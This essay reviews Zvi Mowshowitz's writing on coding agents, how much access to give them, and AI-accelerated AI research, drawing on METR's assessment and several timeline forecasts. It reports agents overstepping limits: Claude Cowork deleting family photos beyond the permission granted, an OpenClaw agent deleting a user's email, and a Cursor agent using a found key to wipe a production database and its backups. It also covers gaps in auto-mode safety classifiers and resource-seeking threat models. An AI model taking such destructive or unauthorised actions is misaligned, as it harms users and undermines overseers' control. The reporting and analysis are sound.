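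In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz admitted that he was not a skilled or ambitious enough coder to judge Codex and Opus for "hardcore professional agentic coding tasks", so he relied on other people's reports, which disagreed. One user said Codex was the first model to push back on his plans, while Opus built whatever he asked for. This was the report that excited Mowshowitz most. Another user gave both models the same problem and found that Codex was too eager to agree, while Opus objected at the right moments. Mowshowitz concluded that serious users should try both, and planned to compare them on his next substantial project.

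Mowshowitz trusted OpenAI's model more than its publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed a post saying that nearly all the best engineers its author knew were switching to Codex. Mowshowitz pointed out that the replies didn't support the claim, and he objected to companies trying to win by announcing that they had already won.

By May he was considering Codex for repetitive work in his web browser, where Claude had not been practical for him. He still treated Claude Code as the leading product. Each company has released several models since then, and users still report specific strengths and failures. In October Willison described a game studio that had given an Anthropic model, Fable 5, a great deal of autonomy. When the team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to fix security problems, it turned off the insecure features.

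### What he lets an agent touch

In 2024 Mowshowitz would have run Devin only on a spare computer with no passwords he cared about. By January 2026 he was willing to let Claude Code act in his main email account, even though he could have limited it to reading, because he thought the gains were worth the risk. That access let it find a contact's details one morning in a stored insurance certificate, where he would never have found them himself.

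Later that month he argued that withholding access slows everything down and that Claude had become much less likely to wreck something by accident. Prompt injection still concerned him, but he thought giving access was clearly worth the risk for an individual. He also didn't want the inconvenience of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one.

His firmest limit is on deletion. In March he wrote that he trusted Claude Code for most things but that it was right to be "terrified of mass delete commands". He advised always making backups first, and deleting by hand if anything isn't fully backed up.

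He had just read about Nick Davidov, who had asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. *Claude Coworks* (2026) describes Cowork as essentially Claude Code with a friendlier interface, for people put off by the command line. Cowork asked permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. Then, while renaming things, it accidentally deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, which the permission request hadn't covered. The photos weren't in the trash, because the agent had used the command line, and iCloud had already synced the change. Davidov got them back through an Apple feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

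Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar fright with her email. She told OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people leave running with access to their accounts, to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, a step called compaction, and it lost her instruction in the process. It started deleting her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

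Mowshowitz suggested an off switch that works remotely, a backup of the email and, preferably, not doing this at all. Yue's case also shows why an instruction in the conversation is weaker than a permission setting in the harness, which stays in force even if the model loses the instruction.

Anthropic then introduced an "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews commands and blocks risky ones. In late March Mowshowitz said he would "totally" run it without a sandbox, because "I have things to do". He was more careful about letting an agent control the whole computer. He told readers to imagine the damage a stranger could do at their unlocked machine, and to assume that an agent might do the same after a prompt injection. Backups can restore lost files but can't undo a leaked password or an email sent in someone's name.

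The available figures support some of that caution. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid destroying data, and in the company's tests it succeeded 88% of the time, up from 66% and 76% for earlier models. Mowshowitz noted that it still failed 12% of the time. In April he reported Anthropic's estimate, based on a small sample, that the classifier in its auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions users would have refused. He concluded that auto mode was for people who would otherwise be even less careful.

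A case in May exposed a gap in his advice about backups, which are much less useful if the agent can reach them. An agent running Opus 4.6 in Cursor was fixing a login problem for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. It found an access key that could do almost anything and used it to delete the company's production database. Three months of backups were stored with the database, so the agent deleted those too. The hosting company eventually recovered the data.

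Mowshowitz mostly agreed with a Twitter user who thought the model had acted out of anger at abusive instructions, which included an obscene order never to guess. The evidence for this is weak. One reader replied that kind users also tend to write longer prompts, and that the extra context may be what helps. Another thought Claude had made a mistake. Whatever led to the wrong command, it did so much damage because the key was too powerful and the backups were badly placed.

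File deletions continued after the series ended. In July Willison quoted a statement about reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when people gave it full access and ran Codex without a sandbox.

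## From writing code to doing AI research: his argument about timelines

In 2024, Mowshowitz saw recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a greater danger from coding agents than lost files or leaked passwords. In RSI, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same more effectively. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. In *On Devin*, Mowshowitz described a practical way RSI could begin.

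### The argument in *On Devin*

AI companies were optimising their strongest models for writing code, and were building agents that could plan and finish software projects without human involvement. Making an AI model is largely software work, so a good enough coding agent could help build its successor, which could then do more of the work on the next one. Mowshowitz thought this was the path of least resistance to agents capable of causing serious trouble. When Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, remarked that the world was moving towards software written by software, Mowshowitz replied that in such cases the only numbers are "one, two and many".

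He expected trouble even without self-improvement. Devin's makers had designed it to get around obstacles, and he thought that at some point a much more capable version would go after whatever it lacked to finish a job, such as more computing power, more access, or somebody's cooperation. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals tend to find the same resources useful.

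Competition would make it worse, because giving an agent the most freedom to act is usually the most economically efficient choice, and people will tend to make that choice even if they all mean well. He also expected someone to build an open-source imitation of Devin that anyone could combine with any freely available model.

He later gave Claude Code access to his email, a small example of that economic pressure. There is less evidence that agents seek resources. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did use an access key it had found, but that is much less serious than acquiring computing power or persuading people to help it.

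Mowshowitz wrote that Devin 1 would not be able to build Devin 2 on its own, though it would presumably help. He expected it to take "at least 3-5 years" before AI could automate software engineering, which did not seem like many years to him. Counting from March 2024, that means March 2027 to March 2029 at the earliest, so only full automation before March 2027 would prove him wrong.

With three months to go, agents do much of the job but not all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares models by the longest tasks they can complete about half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a person. The figure was about four minutes for the best Claude model of March 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, about 180 times as long. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, but engineers were still setting the goals and reviewing the results.

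A commenter on LessWrong thought Mowshowitz was watching the wrong milestone. They expected AI research to be easier to automate than developing and maintaining a large application like Photoshop, so the automation of software development might not come first as a warning. This is plausible because Mowshowitz had identified maintainable code as the hardest part of software engineering for an agent, and much of research doesn't need it, since researchers can throw away the code for an experiment once it has produced a result.

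### "Welcome to recursive self-improvement"

By February 2026 Mowshowitz was writing as though recursive self-improvement had begun. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, he welcomed readers to it and called the two-month gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "probably the new normal, until things get even faster than that". He used the same greeting as the title of a weekly post that month, and put reports of Claude Code and Codex building themselves under the heading "Welcome To The Takeoff".

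The pace of releases is weak evidence, since a company can release models more often by making each one a smaller improvement. OpenAI's account of its own work is more relevant, though it describes people still doing research, with a better tool. In a passage Dean Ball quotes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), the company reported that Codex was speeding up its research projects, and that many of its staff considered their jobs fundamentally different from two months earlier.

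A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's February weekly post objected to calling this self-improvement. The reader asked for one concrete case in which a model had worked as an agent towards a broad goal, such as reducing training time, instead of amplifying human effort. Claims that one model had written some percentage of the next, the reader said, only made things less clear. The reader thought Ball had come closer by describing AI research as largely optimising software and designing and testing experiments, but said that the term "self-improvement" ought to have frightening implications, which these tasks did not seem to have.

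The other readers offered examples. One had left Claude running for eight hours to write a tool for analysing code in an obscure programming language. Another linked to an agent that had spent a night optimising itself and cut its running costs by 98%. The sceptic was impressed by the second but pointed out that the agent had improved only the program around the model and left the model itself unchanged.

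The disagreement is partly about what RSI means. Willison defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors", and by that definition it had certainly started. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Mowshowitz's greeting is accurate only in Willison's sense. The sceptical reader was asking about RSI in Anthropic's sense, and suggested judging any example by who sets the objective, who proposes the change and who authorises its use.

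Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in a podcast interview that spring. According to Labenz's summary in *Zvi's Mic Works!*, he thought recent events had taken AI from the beginning of its story to the middle, and that the endgame would start when AIs were driving so much of the progress that human research talent no longer mattered. So he was not claiming that researchers had become dispensable when he announced recursive self-improvement.

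His argument therefore depends on three claims that need different evidence: that AI writes the code, that it speeds up research, and that it replaces the researchers. Anthropic's figures establish that AI writes most of the code at one leading company, but the other two claims are harder to show.

### Does faster coding mean faster research?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-delayed repairs.

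In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would produce without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much with the model. METR's 2025 trial had discredited this kind of estimate, and Anthropic cites METR's research in explaining why it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Even an accurate figure for coding would not carry over directly to research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

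1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher would work only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic has run into this limit, since its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

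A commenter on LessWrong made the same objection from experience, arguing that the best AI engineers can already implement a well-specified idea in a few hours, so the slow part must be finding a good idea and working out the right form of it. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the objection to AI 2027, a scenario in which automated AI research leads rapidly to superintelligence, but still calls the scenario the best-researched argument for short timelines.

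Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, reasoned in the opposite direction, from the amount of code produced to how much the rest of the job limits a researcher. If coding and the rest of the job were needed in fixed proportions, and each took half of a researcher's time, then even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code produced. But Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much. Kwa concluded that the rest of the job must be less of a bottleneck than those assumptions imply, and that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could accomplish.

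His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, because Anthropic itself says its staff use Claude for work they would previously have left undone. One reader of Kwa's note reported that their team could now test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him. The eightfold figure therefore doesn't establish how much faster research has become, and a direct measurement would be better.

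### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the closest thing to one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress by the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks, so the result does not depend on how productive employees feel or how much code they write.

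METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and that other causes explained the rest. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was.

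The estimate is sensitive to choices in the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained that difference by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. Salvaggio is suspicious of the circumstances. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry and notes that the assessment came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to go public benefits if investors believe its products are improving themselves.

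That is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's own figures, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reviewer trying to help sell shares would be unlikely to suggest that the company had been slow to notice a warning sign.

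Mowshowitz responded four days later in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He said the result was what had "obviously" been happening and changed his views only slightly, since he had already made the major changes. He was more surprised that other people were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic had already estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 times in its documentation for recent models.

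Those earlier estimates support him, since 1.9 is only slightly higher than 1.7. He was less fair in a later post, where he asked why anyone had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying. He had himself objected to OpenAI's habit of announcing that it was winning. An outside check is valuable because the companies have an interest in the answer, and this one included data from unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledged that with only the public models, someone could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump.

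He also went somewhat further than METR on the redacted evidence. He read METR as implying that it had seen a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The redactions matter most for predicting what happens next. If research stayed at twice its earlier pace, that would be a large change but not an explosion. One of Mowshowitz's readers had imagined AI as a mere tool that compressed 50 years of work into 50 weeks. At METR's rate, that work would take 25 years. An explosion requires faster research to produce AI that speeds up research still more, without something else slowing the process.

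Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, states this condition explicitly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where she says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz also wrote that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away. He listed as one of the assessment's central conclusions that no bottleneck had been observed, then regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He wanted Congress to demand the complete version.

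### Can it replace the researchers?

Anthropic divides research into deciding which experiments are worth running and carrying them out. Claude is already better than people at some of the work of carrying them out. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

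This is close to what Mowshowitz's sceptical reader had asked for, an agent pursuing a goal like reducing training time, though the scale is small. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and cautions against reading it as a gain in real training.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which goes well beyond writing code on request. But people had chosen the problem and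 decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing problems and knowing when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tested part of it by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

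It is easy to read too much into these figures, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but it does not show that Claude could direct a research programme, which would require recognising good decisions as well as avoiding bad ones.

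Anthropic replies that taste may matter less than researchers like to think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas arrive years apart. It adds that even if people still had to choose the direction, each could steer far more work. This is a good argument that AI will keep speeding up research, but it doesn't show that AI can replace the people who choose the direction. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's methods can produce that ability.

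The forecasts show how much disagreement this leaves. Two of them concern a "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says this exists roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. People might still contribute at that point, so such an AI could arrive before human talent stops mattering altogether, which was Mowshowitz's test for the endgame.

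Lifland and colleagues belong to the team behind AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment, they all thought such a researcher was likely in 2027. They calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of their scenario.

Mowshowitz gave his own forecast on 18 November in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought the AI 2027 team had moved in the right direction, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down.

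Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, had made a similar forecast in May. In *Import AI 455*, he gives a probability of at least 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor, with no humans involved, by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is more cautious about the same date, even though its author had nearly doubled an earlier estimate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains that he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade until he changed his mind this autumn.

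| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027; surprised if nothing close by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | AI research and development with no humans involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Slightly under 30% by the end of 2028 |
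| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |

Redwood Research's lower figure comes from an author who expects AI to become extremely good at huge programming tasks if they need few new ideas and the results can be checked easily and cheaply, but who still thinks full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 is less likely than not. This distinction between programming and research bears directly on Mowshowitz's argument. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks. An agent can practise those against a clear score, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing.

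In *On Devin*, in 2024, Mowshowitz thought AI would need at least until 2027 to 2029 to automate software engineering. He now thinks it could well automate AI research in the same period, a step he had treated as later and more dangerous. He warns against treating 2027 as the baseline, because past data are noisy and a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He wants plans that would work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later, and says he has not seen one that would make a 2027 arrival likely to go well.
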